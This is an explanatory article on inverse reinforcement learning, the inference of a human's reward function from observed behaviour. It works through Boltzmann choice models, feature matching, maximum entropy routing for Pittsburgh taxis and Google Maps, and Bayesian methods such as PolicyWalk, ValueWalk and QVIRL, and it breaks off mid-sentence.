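# Learning a human's reward function from behaviour when its parameters cannot be observed

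## The reward as an unknown quantity

A reward function assigns a number to each situation that a machine can be in, and reinforcement learning is the family of methods for finding behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In chess the function is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. It is harder to write down for household work, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats an older complaint that reinforcement learning gives no guidance on what the reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg should be. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a person's observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

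Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, followed with methods for solving it when the observed behaviour is optimal. They wanted to recover the reward rather than just copy the behaviour because they considered the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates transfer with a driving example. A robot that has only copied an expert's turns has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited, but one that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can still plan a route there. By 2000, economists had spent decades inferring preferences from choices, and Rawat and Rust show how the two fields separately arrived at nearly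 the same equations.

Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, thinks people are terrible at writing down a reward, and cites King Midas as an example. She adds that the right reward differs between people, since some drivers are more aggressive than others, so even a skilled engineer could not write one reward that suits everybody.

### States, policies and returns

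The usual setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. It also has a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory ξ, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

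R(ξ) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and with γ = 1 a reward far in the future counts as much as one now. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The reward function is part of the problem's definition, so the goal is known with certainty, and solving the problem means finding a good policy for that reward function.

IRL takes the reward out of the definition. The reward can instead be written as R(s; θ), where θ is a list of numbers that picks out one function from a family of possible rewards. The human knows θ, at least in the sense that her choices depend on it, though she may be unable to state it. The robot does not know θ. Dragan points out that if the robot exists to help this person, θ determines the robot's own objective as well as hers, and the robot has no direct access to it.

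### Weighted features and neural networks

Most work in the field uses one of two families of reward. In a linear reward, the designer first chooses features φ(s), each measuring one property of a state, such as speed or distance to the kerb. The reward is their weighted sum, R(s; θ) = θ·φ(s), where θ is the vector of weights.

The linear form has a convenient algebraic property. The weights are constants, so one can pull them out of the expected return:

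E[Σ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ)] = θ · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = θ·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature counts, which are the expected discounted sums of each feature along its behaviour. A policy affects its expected return only through this vector. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot whose feature counts equal the human's therefore earns the same expected return as the human, whatever the true θ is.

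This approach assumes that the designer's list of features contains everything the person cares about. If she minds the noise and no feature measures it, no setting of the weights can represent that, and the robot will attribute her detours to the features it does have.

The alternative is to let a neural network compute the reward from the raw state, such as a camera image. Here θ is the set of all the network's weights. Nobody has to list features in advance, because the network learns its own during training. But there are a great many weights, and a single weight no longer has a meaning that one could check against common sense. A linear reward for driving may have only a handful of parameters to estimate from the data. By contrast, Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference reward for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, which its builders fitted to 110 million trips, more choices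 than most robots will ever observe their owner make. The builders believe it is the largest published real-world application of IRL, and report an improvement of 16 to 24 per cent in global route quality.

In both families, judging whether a candidate θ explains a person's behaviour generally requires working out what good behaviour under that θ would be. This means solving the decision process again for each candidate, which can take a lot of computation. Rawat and Rust point out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe them. Even with only ten positions per joint, an arm with seven joints has ten million configurations.

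### How a choice becomes evidence

Suppose the robot sees its owner walk around a lawn when she could have cut across it. She may dislike treading on grass, or she may have been daydreaming or not have noticed the shortcut. The robot cannot tell which from the walk alone, and it can learn about θ from the walk only if it has a model of how θ affects her choice of route. Dragan calls this an observation model. It gives the probability of each action the person might take, for each value of θ. Roboticists need the same kind of model for any sensor, because they cannot interpret a reading without knowing how the sensor errs.

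*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, and translates each option into robot trajectories, which the reward function can score. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have taken, and for a comparison, they are the two trajectories the robot showed her. An instruction such as "Do not go over the water" can't be scored until one specifies which trajectories it stands for.

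The standard model of the choice itself is Boltzmann rationality. The person picks option c from the set C with probability

P(c | θ) = exp(β R(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β R(c′; θ)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality coefficient β says how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random; as β grows without limit she always takes the best. In between, mistakes happen, and expensive mistakes happen less often than cheap ones.

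With two options, dividing through by the numerator leaves

P(c₁ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(c₁; θ) − R(c₂; θ)])).

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, and most work on learning from human preferences uses the Boltzmann model in this form. The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. It also takes little computation, whereas the sum for a demonstration runs over every trajectory the person could have taken. With four moves available at each of twenty steps, there are about a trillion possible sequences of moves.

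Several unrelated accounts of human choice lead to the Boltzmann formula. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents two of them. In the economists' version, the person maximises her reward perfectly, but that reward includes a random shock that only she can see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, her choices look Boltzmann-rational to an observer. In the machine-learning version, she maximises return plus a bonus for randomness. Jeon and colleagues derive the same rule for someone who settles for a choice that is good enough on average. This agreement is reassuring about the mathematics but is weaker evidence about how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that noise around the best option cannot account for all the ways in which humans fall short of it.

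### One walk around the lawn

Given a prior P(θ), the robot's belief before the walk, Bayes' rule turns the choice into a new belief:

P(θ | c) ∝ P(c | θ) P(θ).

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and each grass cell a further −θ, where θ is either 0 or 3 with equal probability. Rewards are not discounted. The owner can take a four-step dirt path or a two-step path entirely on grass. The reward is linear, with steps and grass cells as its features. Their counts are 4 and 0 for the dirt path, and 2 and 2 for the grass path. The dirt path has a return of −4 for either value of θ, while the grass path has a return of −2 if θ = 0 and −8 if θ = 3.

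She takes the dirt path. With β = 1, the probability of that choice is 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119 if θ = 0, and 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982 if θ = 3. The priors are equal, so the probability that θ = 3 becomes 0.982/(0.982 + 0.119) = 0.89. If she had walked across the grass, it would have fallen to 0.02.

How far the belief moves depends heavily on β, which the robot has had to assume:

| β | P(dirt path), θ = 0 | P(dirt path), θ = 3 | Belief in θ = 3 afterwards |
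|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.599 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.982 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The robot's inference also depends on the set of options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* says the Boltzmann model satisfies a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, while *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says the model violates it. The former is correct, because the ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(β[R(c₁; θ) − R(c₂; θ)]), which doesn't depend on any third option. But this property causes trouble. Suppose the robot's list contains the short path twice, as two tracks a hand's breadth apart. If θ = 0, the probability of the dirt path falls from 0.119 to 0.063, because the grass now has two entries in the sum. The same walk then leaves the robot with a belief of 0.94, although nothing about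 the garden or its owner has changed. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may get the set of options wrong when nobody observes it directly.

The problem is worse if the owner does not know that the short path exists. Each time she walks round, the odds on θ = 3 multiply by about 8.2. After ten walks they exceed a billion to one, although she may not mind the grass at all, and more data of the same kind only makes the robot more certain. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses a related gap. Boltzmann rationality models imperfect optimisation but not learning, so the paper also assumes that the person's own estimate of the reward approaches the truth over time.

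### A best guess or a belief

The robot could also have skipped most of this arithmetic and kept only the value of θ that makes the observed choice most likely, which is 3. This is a point estimate, a single value of θ used as if it were the truth. The estimate would be 3 after one walk or ten, so it doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. The probability that θ is 3 does reflect the added evidence, rising from 0.89 after the first walk to 0.985 after the second.

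Point estimates are common in practice, largely because they take less computation. Jeon and colleagues note that the full Bayesian update is often intractable, so much work computes only a maximum-likelihood value of θ, more recently for the weights of a neural network. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL, which keeps a full probability distribution over rewards, had worked only in fairly simple environments such as small grids, while other methods had worked on simulated robots with continuous movement. Ng and Russell had already found that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and used a rule of thumb to select one.

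Whether selecting a single estimate does any harm depends on what the robot has to do next. If it crosses the garden on an errand of its own, it takes the dirt path whether it trusts the estimate θ = 3 or keeps the belief and maximises expected return. Under the belief, the average θ of 2.68 is enough to calculate the expected returns here, which are −7.35 for the grass and −4 for the dirt path. The two approaches differ if the robot can first ask its owner about the grass and she answers truthfully. Her answer is worth nothing to a robot that treats θ = 3 as certain, but under the belief it has a 0.11 chance of saving two steps, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 0.22 of a step. Before the owner's first walk, when the odds were even, the answer would have been worth a whole step.

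## Learning a weighted sum of features from drivers

A robot can sometimes serve a person well without a good estimate of θ. Abbeel and Ng (2004) developed this idea in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using driving as their example. A driver trades off speed against the distance to the next car, the kerb and pedestrians, and against the number of lane changes. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but did not believe they could state the right weights with any confidence. They report that engineers usually adjust a hand-written reward until the behaviour looks right. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and uses a demonstration in place of hand-chosen weights.

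### Matching feature counts

The method needs a model of the environment, a reinforcement learning program that can find the best policy for any given reward, and recorded trajectories of the demonstrator, whom Abbeel and Ng call the expert. It then runs as follows:

1. Average the discounted feature totals over the expert's trajectories. This gives an estimate of her feature counts, μ_E.
2. Pick a policy at random and compute its feature counts.
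3. Find the weights θ, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. In symbols, maximise over θ the smallest value of θ·(μ_E − μⱼ), where j runs over those policies. Call the result t.
4. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
5. Otherwise compute the best policy for the reward θ·φ(s), add it and its feature counts to the list, and go back to step 3.

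We can run this by hand in the garden from the previous section, adding a third route that takes ten steps along the hedge and crosses no grass. If we count steps first and grass cells second, the feature counts are (4, 0) for the dirt path, (2, 2) for the grass route and (10, 0) for the hedge route. The owner takes the dirt path, and the program happens to start with the grass route. The weights that best separate (4, 0) from (2, 2) are +0.71 for a step and −0.71 for a grass cell, which would mean that she enjoys walking. The best route under those weights is the hedge route. The dirt path must now score higher than both other routes, and the weights become −0.24 for a step and −0.97 for a grass cell. The dirt path is best under these weights, and its counts equal the owner's, so the program stops.

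The final weights make a grass cell four times as costly as a step. But the owner would have taken the same walk under any weights that make a step cost something and a grass cell cost more than a step, so the ratio of four is an accident of the method. The accident does no harm here. Suppose a policy π has feature counts within ε of the expert's. Then, for every θ of length at most 1,

|θ·μ(π) − θ·μ_E| = |θ·(μ(π) − μ_E)|

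≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 · ε.

The first line only collects terms. The second uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The bound holds for every θ, including the expert's, so we don't need to know the expert's θ. The limit on the length of θ fixes the scale of the reward, which is necessary because doubling all the weights would double the loss.

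The stopping rule does not quite guarantee this result. When the program stops, the list contains a policy within ε of the expert for each θ, but different θs may need different policies. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person look through the list and choose one. Alternatively, the program can pick a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature counts as close as possible to μ_E.

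They also prove how many demonstrations are enough. With k features and an allowed failure probability of δ, the number is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

For fifteen features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 19,000 trajectories. This is for the worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried a reward, a handful of demonstrations brought the program close to the expert's performance. Programs that copied the expert's actions needed many more demonstrations. If the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in the linear approximation.

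### Five styles of driving

In the driving simulator, the car travels along a highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It can't brake, so it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. Fifteen features record the car's lane or verge and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous, and the program ran for 30 iterations on each.

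| Style | Collision count, human | Collision count, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | +0.108 |
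| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | +0.009 |

Judged by eye, the learned car reproduced each driving style, and the weights on collisions have sensible signs. But in the nasty style, the human spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane and the learned car only 32 per cent. The driver who kept to the verge spent 71 per cent of the time there, yet the program gave the verge a slightly lower weight than the right lane. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. They had no true reward to score the result against, and they chose the policy for each style by inspection, so the results depend partly on human judgement of good imitation.

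### A game against the least favourable weights

The guarantee cuts both ways. A policy that stays within ε of the expert's return for every θ can't do much worse than she does, but it can't do much better either, and Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, saw this as a drawback when the expert drives badly. They replaced the matching with a game between two players. The apprentice chooses a policy, or a lottery over policies, and an opponent chooses the weights:

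v* = max over π of min over θ of θ·(μ(π) − μ_E).

The opponent can choose any non-negative weights that sum to 1, and it chooses those under which the apprentice does worst relative to the expert. This is worst-case planning for an unknown reward, and it came well before work that balances the worst case against the average. The demonstration only sets the standard that the apprentice has to meet under all the allowed weights. The program never estimates θ or uses the demonstration to rule out any weights.

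The apprentice can always do at least as well as the expert, because v*, the margin over the expert that it can guarantee, is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* stays the same if the opponent chooses the reward first. The apprentice then faces a known reward, and the best policy for a known reward earns at least as much as the expert's policy.

The value v* can also be positive. Because the score is linear in θ, the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the apprentice compares worst with the expert. The value v* is therefore the largest margin by which any policy can beat the expert on every feature at once. The apprentice can improve on the expert in this way only because the designer has already stated, by requiring non-negative weights, that more of each feature is good. Syed and Schapire advise a designer who is unsure about a feature to include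 both the feature and its negative. No policy can collect more of both than the expert does, so v* falls to zero and the apprentice goes back to imitation.

To find the policy, their program starts with equal weights on the features and computes the best policy for those weights. It then shifts weight from the features on which that policy compares well with the expert to those on which it does worse, and repeats. The result is a random choice, with equal probabilities, among all the policies found. The bound on the number of rounds grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, while Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k. Going from 10 features to 100 therefore doubles the newer bound and multiplies the older one by 20.

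They tested both programs on a three-lane road with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A fast driver who did not care about collisions had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's program copied that rate, while the new program drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A bad driver went slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's program copied this driver too, while the new program drove at medium speed with no collisions.

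The first of these results goes beyond what the theory guarantees. The fast driver was already at top speed, so no policy could beat him on every feature, and v* was zero. The apprentice had to stay fast in case speed was all that mattered, which probably explains why it still crashed so often. In the second case, the demonstrator's attempts to hit cars suggest a negative weight on avoiding them, but the game does not allow negative weights, so the apprentice acted against this evidence. That is a clear improvement if she is merely incompetent. If she has unusual wishes, the apprentice will follow the designer's assumption instead of those wishes, however many demonstrations she gives.

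Syed and Schapire also removed the expert by setting μ_E to zero. The program then drove at medium speed without collisions, which they call the best policy for the worst-case reward. Under their scaling of the features, though, driving slowly and safely would score equally well. The speed feature never falls below ½ and the other two never rise above ½, so the opponent gains nothing by putting weight on speed. The worst case therefore depends partly on how the designer scaled the features.

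### Maximum entropy over routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had a different complaint about matching feature counts. When a demonstration is imperfect, many different lotteries over policies match it equally well, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principle for choosing one. Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over routes that has the highest entropy among those that match. Such a distribution prefers one route to another only as far as the matching requires. It turns out to have the form

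P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ·φ(ξ)) / Z(θ),

where φ(ξ) is the sum of the features along route ξ, and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all possible routes. This is the Boltzmann model applied to whole routes, with β absorbed into the size of θ.

The weights follow from maximum likelihood. The log-probability of an observed route is θ·φ(ξ) − log Z(θ), and its gradient with respect to θ is

φ(ξ) − Σ P(ξ′ | θ) φ(ξ′).

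Averaged over many trips, the gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the counts expected under the model. If drivers cover more interstate miles than the model predicts, the weight on interstate miles goes up. At the best fit the two sets of counts are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies. On a road network, where the same turn always leads to the same place, every peak of the likelihood is a global maximum, so the search can't get stuck at a worse one.

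Suppose that in the garden, with the hedge route removed and the penalty for each step fixed at 1, the owner takes the dirt path on eight walks out of ten and steps on an average of 0.4 grass cells per walk. With a grass penalty of 3, the model's average is only 0.04, so the penalty is too high. Lowering it to 1.69 makes the two averages match. If she never walks on the grass, no finite penalty makes them match, because the model always gives the grass some probability, and the best-fitting penalty grows without limit.

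Two sweeps through the road network are enough to compute the sum over routes, even for a city. A backward sweep from the destination adds up, for each junction, the exponentiated rewards of all routes from there to the destination. The relative sizes of these totals give the probability of each turn. A forward sweep from the starting point then uses the turn probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each road segment, and hence the expected feature counts.

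Other probabilistic models of the time applied the Boltzmann formula at each junction, comparing the best routes available after each turn. Ziebart and colleagues compare this approach with theirs using three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third, while the junction model gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. They regard the unequal probabilities as a defect, since routes with equal rewards should be equally likely. Equal probabilities can also be wrong, because a driver may well think of the two overlapping routes as one if they differ by only a side street. This is the same problem as the duplicated grass track. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews several corrections that transport researchers have developed for overlapping routes.

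### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They represented the roads around Pittsburgh as a decision process with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between segments as actions. Each trip has its own destination, where the costs stop, but all trips share the same weights. The 22 features count the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed category and in each category for number of lanes, and the turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left.

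The researchers split the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded those that were too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the remainder and tested them on 7,403 other trips. Each model predicted the route from its start and destination.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
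| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Junction-by-junction model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Junction-by-junction model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning, a method from 2006, looks for a single reward that makes the demonstrated routes better than all the alternatives by a clear margin, and it has trouble when drivers are inconsistent. The maximum entropy model's lead over each rival is statistically significant, but its lead over the best of them is about two percentage points. Replacing travel time with learned weights gave a larger gain, from 43 to 51 per cent, and the junction model already included that change. The maximum entropy model's advantage is clearer in the probabilities. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the routes drivers took was nearly three times the junction model's.

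With so few features, one can still interpret the weights. Ziebart and colleagues converted them into seconds, using interstate driving at 65 miles per hour as the standard, and found a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, in addition to its other penalties. This makes a route with many short streets less attractive than its length alone would suggest.

### From one city to Google Maps

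Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the approach to a worldwide network of 200 million states. Learning a reward is more practical than learning a policy at this size, because a policy would need separate turn probabilities for every destination. Google can instead compute and store each road segment's reward once, then run an ordinary graph search whenever somebody asks for a route.

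They compared three kinds of reward: a linear one with 3,900 weights, a neural network with 144,000, and one with a separate parameter for every road segment, which accounts for the 360 million. The score counts a suggested route only if it matches the traveller's route exactly. The figures below are for driving in nine test cities, including Cairo, Cologne and Orlando. The learned rewards all use the training method Barnes and colleagues developed.

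| Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 40.3% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Linear | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 46.3% |
| One parameter per road segment | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus one parameter per segment | 50.3% |

The neural network adds less than one point to the linear reward, while the individual segment parameters add almost four. Worldwide, the combined reward raised exact matches for driving from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, so about half of trips still don't match. This relative gain of 16 per cent is the lower end of the 16 to 24 per cent improvement that Google reports. The upper end is for mopeds and other two-wheelers. In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes (2023) calls both gains global but gives two-wheeler match rates only for the nine cities, where they rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent. He also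 mentions wins in live experiments with users but gives no figures.

Barnes and colleagues' training method saves computation by shortening the part of the calculation that considers every route. For the first H road segments it works out the probabilities of all possible continuations, as Ziebart and colleagues did, and beyond that it assumes that the driver takes the single best route. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, carefully for the next few turns and roughly after that. The paper describes training with H = 10 as 70 per cent faster than with the full calculation; by one reading of its comparison, training took 70 per cent less time. Accuracy was only very slightly higher. Full maximum entropy training reached 50.1 per cent with the same combined reward, so the choice of reward family mattered far more than the choice of training method.

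Some of the largest segment parameters have little to do with drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map had marked a road as private because of a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. Drivers knew the gate was practically never closed and drove through, so training gave that segment a large positive reward. In Spokane, a segment that the map wrongly showed as drivable received a large negative reward. Both corrections improve the suggested routes, but the program has stored facts about particular roads as if they were preferences, and these are useless on any other road.

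Tran and colleagues argue more generally that a flexible reward can absorb observation errors, routes that were not available, congestion, and how the data were selected. Selection is a concern for Google because its trips came from people who had navigation switched on. A trip that follows the suggested route is evidence about the old route planner as well as the driver. Barnes and colleagues accept that, even after careful data cleaning, their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want.

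Later work has mostly made the reward or the predictor more flexible. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) describes a 2023 model by Zhao and Liang whose reward depends on the trip's context, and RoutesFormer, a 2024 system that predicts routes from longer-range patterns in past trajectories. Tran and colleagues find good evidence that such methods can plan across large networks and learn context-dependent rewards, but much less evidence on real interventions or on transfer between networks. They warn that a reward that reproduces today's trips may not predict what drivers will do after a new toll or a road closure, although transfer to new situations was a main reason for learning a reward.

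### What one best-fitting θ leaves out

Ziebart and colleagues fitted a single θ to all 25 taxi drivers, and Barnes and colleagues fitted one to all the travellers in each region. Suppose half the drivers in a city always take the ring road and the other half always go through the centre. The best-fitting single reward makes the two routes equally good. It correctly predicts an even split across the city, but it also predicts that each driver will use both routes equally often, which none of them do. Ziebart and colleagues thought it would be easy to personalise the weights by watching a single user, and Barnes and colleagues left personalisation to future work. A single user supplies far fewer trips, though, which makes it more important to know how far to trust the estimate.

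A maximum-likelihood estimate of θ doesn't show how certain each parameter is. Even Google's data are thin in places. An average drive covers about 100 road segments, so 110 million trips would give each of the 360 million parameters about 30 passes if traffic were spread evenly, but some segments are rarely used. To keep those segments from getting extreme values, the training includes a penalty that pulls each segment's parameter towards zero. A value of zero may therefore mean that thousands of drivers treated the segment as the rest of the model predicts, or that almost nobody drove there. A belief over θ would be narrow for that parameter in the first case and wide in the second.

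Ziebart and colleagues used Bayes' rule to infer where a driver was going, which the program also couldn't observe. From the first part of a trip, they computed the probability of each of five destinations around Pittsburgh. When a taxi headed west, they could soon rule out the eastern destinations, but the probability stayed divided between two western ones, mostly according to how often drivers went to each. They kept θ fixed at its best-fitting value throughout.

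## Keeping a distribution over rewards in a grid world

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) applied Bayes' rule to the reward function. They argued that behaviour usually contains too little information to single out one reward function. In one of their examples, an expert keeps taking an action that may return her to the same state or move her to either of two others. A high reward in any of the three states would explain her choice, and their method gives each explanation a probability.

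Researchers usually study such methods in a grid world, a small board on which a robot moves one cell at a time. Each cell can have its own reward, so θ is a list with one number per cell. The board is small enough that researchers can compare an approximate belief about θ with a nearly exact one, which is not feasible for a road network as large as Pittsburgh's.

### Prior and likelihood

The prior depends on what the designer knows about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior within fixed bounds if the designer knows nothing more, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero if most states have rewards near zero. If a few goals stand out among many poor states, a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range fits better. They also showed that Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm returns the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior if the expert's policy is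 optimal and fully specified.

The likelihood uses optimal action values. Q*(s, a; θ) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally for θ from then on. For a set D of observed state–action pairs,

P(D | θ) = Π exp(β Q*(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′; θ)),

where the product runs over the observed pairs and each sum over the actions a′ available in that state. This is the Boltzmann model again, applied to single moves. It assumes that the expert isn't exploring and that her policy stays the same over time. Each move counts as separate evidence, so the demonstrations can be fragments with gaps between them, an advantage that *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out.

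### A planning problem inside every sample

Multiplying prior by likelihood gives the belief up to a constant, but that constant is a sum over all possible rewards. Even 16 cells with ten possible rewards each allow 10¹⁶ reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples from the belief by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends more time where the probability is higher. Their version, PolicyWalk, runs as follows:

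1. Start from a random θ and compute the best policy for it.
2. Propose a neighbouring θ by taking a small step.
3. Compute the action values for the proposal, and from them the likelihood.
4. Divide the proposal's prior times likelihood by the current θ's. Move if the ratio is at least 1, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Record the current θ and go back to step 2.

The unknown constant cancels in the ratio, but the third step takes a lot of computation. The action values assume optimal behaviour under the proposed θ, so the program has to plan again to find that behaviour. PolicyWalk saves some work by keeping the old policy while it remains optimal. With the policy fixed, its action values are a linear function of the rewards. When the policy stops being optimal, the program repairs it, usually in a few rounds of planning. It may still have to make this repair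 many thousands of times in one chain.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that the number of steps needed grows only with the square of N, the number of states, if no reward exceeds a constant divided by N. They consider this condition harmless because one can rescale the rewards afterwards. But if β stays fixed, shrinking the rewards makes the expert in the model choose almost at random. Raising β to compensate makes their bound grow exponentially with N.

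Their experiments used random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect simulated demonstrators, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less return.

### From values back to rewards

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the planning by running the calculation in the opposite direction. Their program, ValueWalk, proposes a set of optimal action values and then works out which rewards would produce them:

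R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over actions a′ in the next state s′. If an action is worth 8, the best value in the next state is 10, and γ is 0.8, the reward must be 8 − 0.8 × 10 = 0. Finding the 8 from the rewards would have meant planning all the way to the goal. ValueWalk evaluates the likelihood on the proposed values and the prior on the resulting rewards, with a correction for the change of variables. The calculation also has a simple gradient, so the program can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient to propose distant but still plausible samples.

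The table gives the computing time in seconds per effective sample. Because neighbouring samples in a chain resemble each other, they are not independent, and an effective sample is equivalent to one independent draw.

| Method | 9 cells | 36 cells | 144 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

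On a 144-cell grid, PolicyWalk would take almost three days to produce a thousand effective samples, while ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. ValueWalk's better proposals account for a 13-fold speedup, and its reversed calculation accounts for a further 24-fold speedup.

The samples also show how the cells' rewards depend on each other, which a separate range for each cell would not. On a board of nine cells, the expert walked to a goal worth 10, where the episode ended. The goal's reward was probably positive, but it could also have been mildly negative if the other cells were negative too, because she might have gone there to escape them.

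ValueWalk also works on tasks with continuous states, but it trains slowly. On three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, training took 2 to 19 hours on one graphics processor. A rival method, AVRIL, took one to five minutes.

### Fitting a Gaussian to the belief

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces AVRIL, which uses variational inference. This method picks a family of distributions in advance and adjusts the parameters to bring one member as close as possible to the true belief. Ordinary neural network training then replaces sampling. But AVRIL learns only one set of action values and ties the rewards to it, so its belief about the rewards can become far too narrow. In one test on nine cells, AVRIL's standard deviation for the reward fell below 0.2 in five of them, while accurate sampling gave between 40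 and 64 for the same five.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a method called QVIRL. QVIRL fits a Gaussian distribution to the optimal action values. A neural network gives each value a mean, a standard deviation and a short code, from which the program computes the correlation between any two values. The distribution over rewards then follows from the same equation as in ValueWalk.

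Two steps need approximations. The largest of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian of about the same mean and variance, using a method from 1961. The average of the Boltzmann probabilities over a Gaussian has no known formula, so QVIRL uses a published approximation. Training then adjusts the network to make the expert's moves more probable, with a penalty for moving the reward distribution away from the prior.

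The researchers tested the result on 100 random boards of 64 cells, with five demonstrations of at most five steps each, and used ValueWalk's samples as the reference. If a belief is well calibrated, its 90 per cent ranges should contain the true reward in about 90 per cent of cells. QVIRL's ranges contained it in 90.1 per cent of cells, ValueWalk's in 88.8 per cent and AVRIL's in 52.1 per cent.

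### Why the mean reward is enough

A robot that has one of these beliefs must still choose a policy. Let d(s; π) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s under policy π. The return of π under a particular θ is the sum of d(s; π) R(s; θ) over all states. The visits depend on the policy and the environment but not on θ, so averaging over the belief affects only the rewards:

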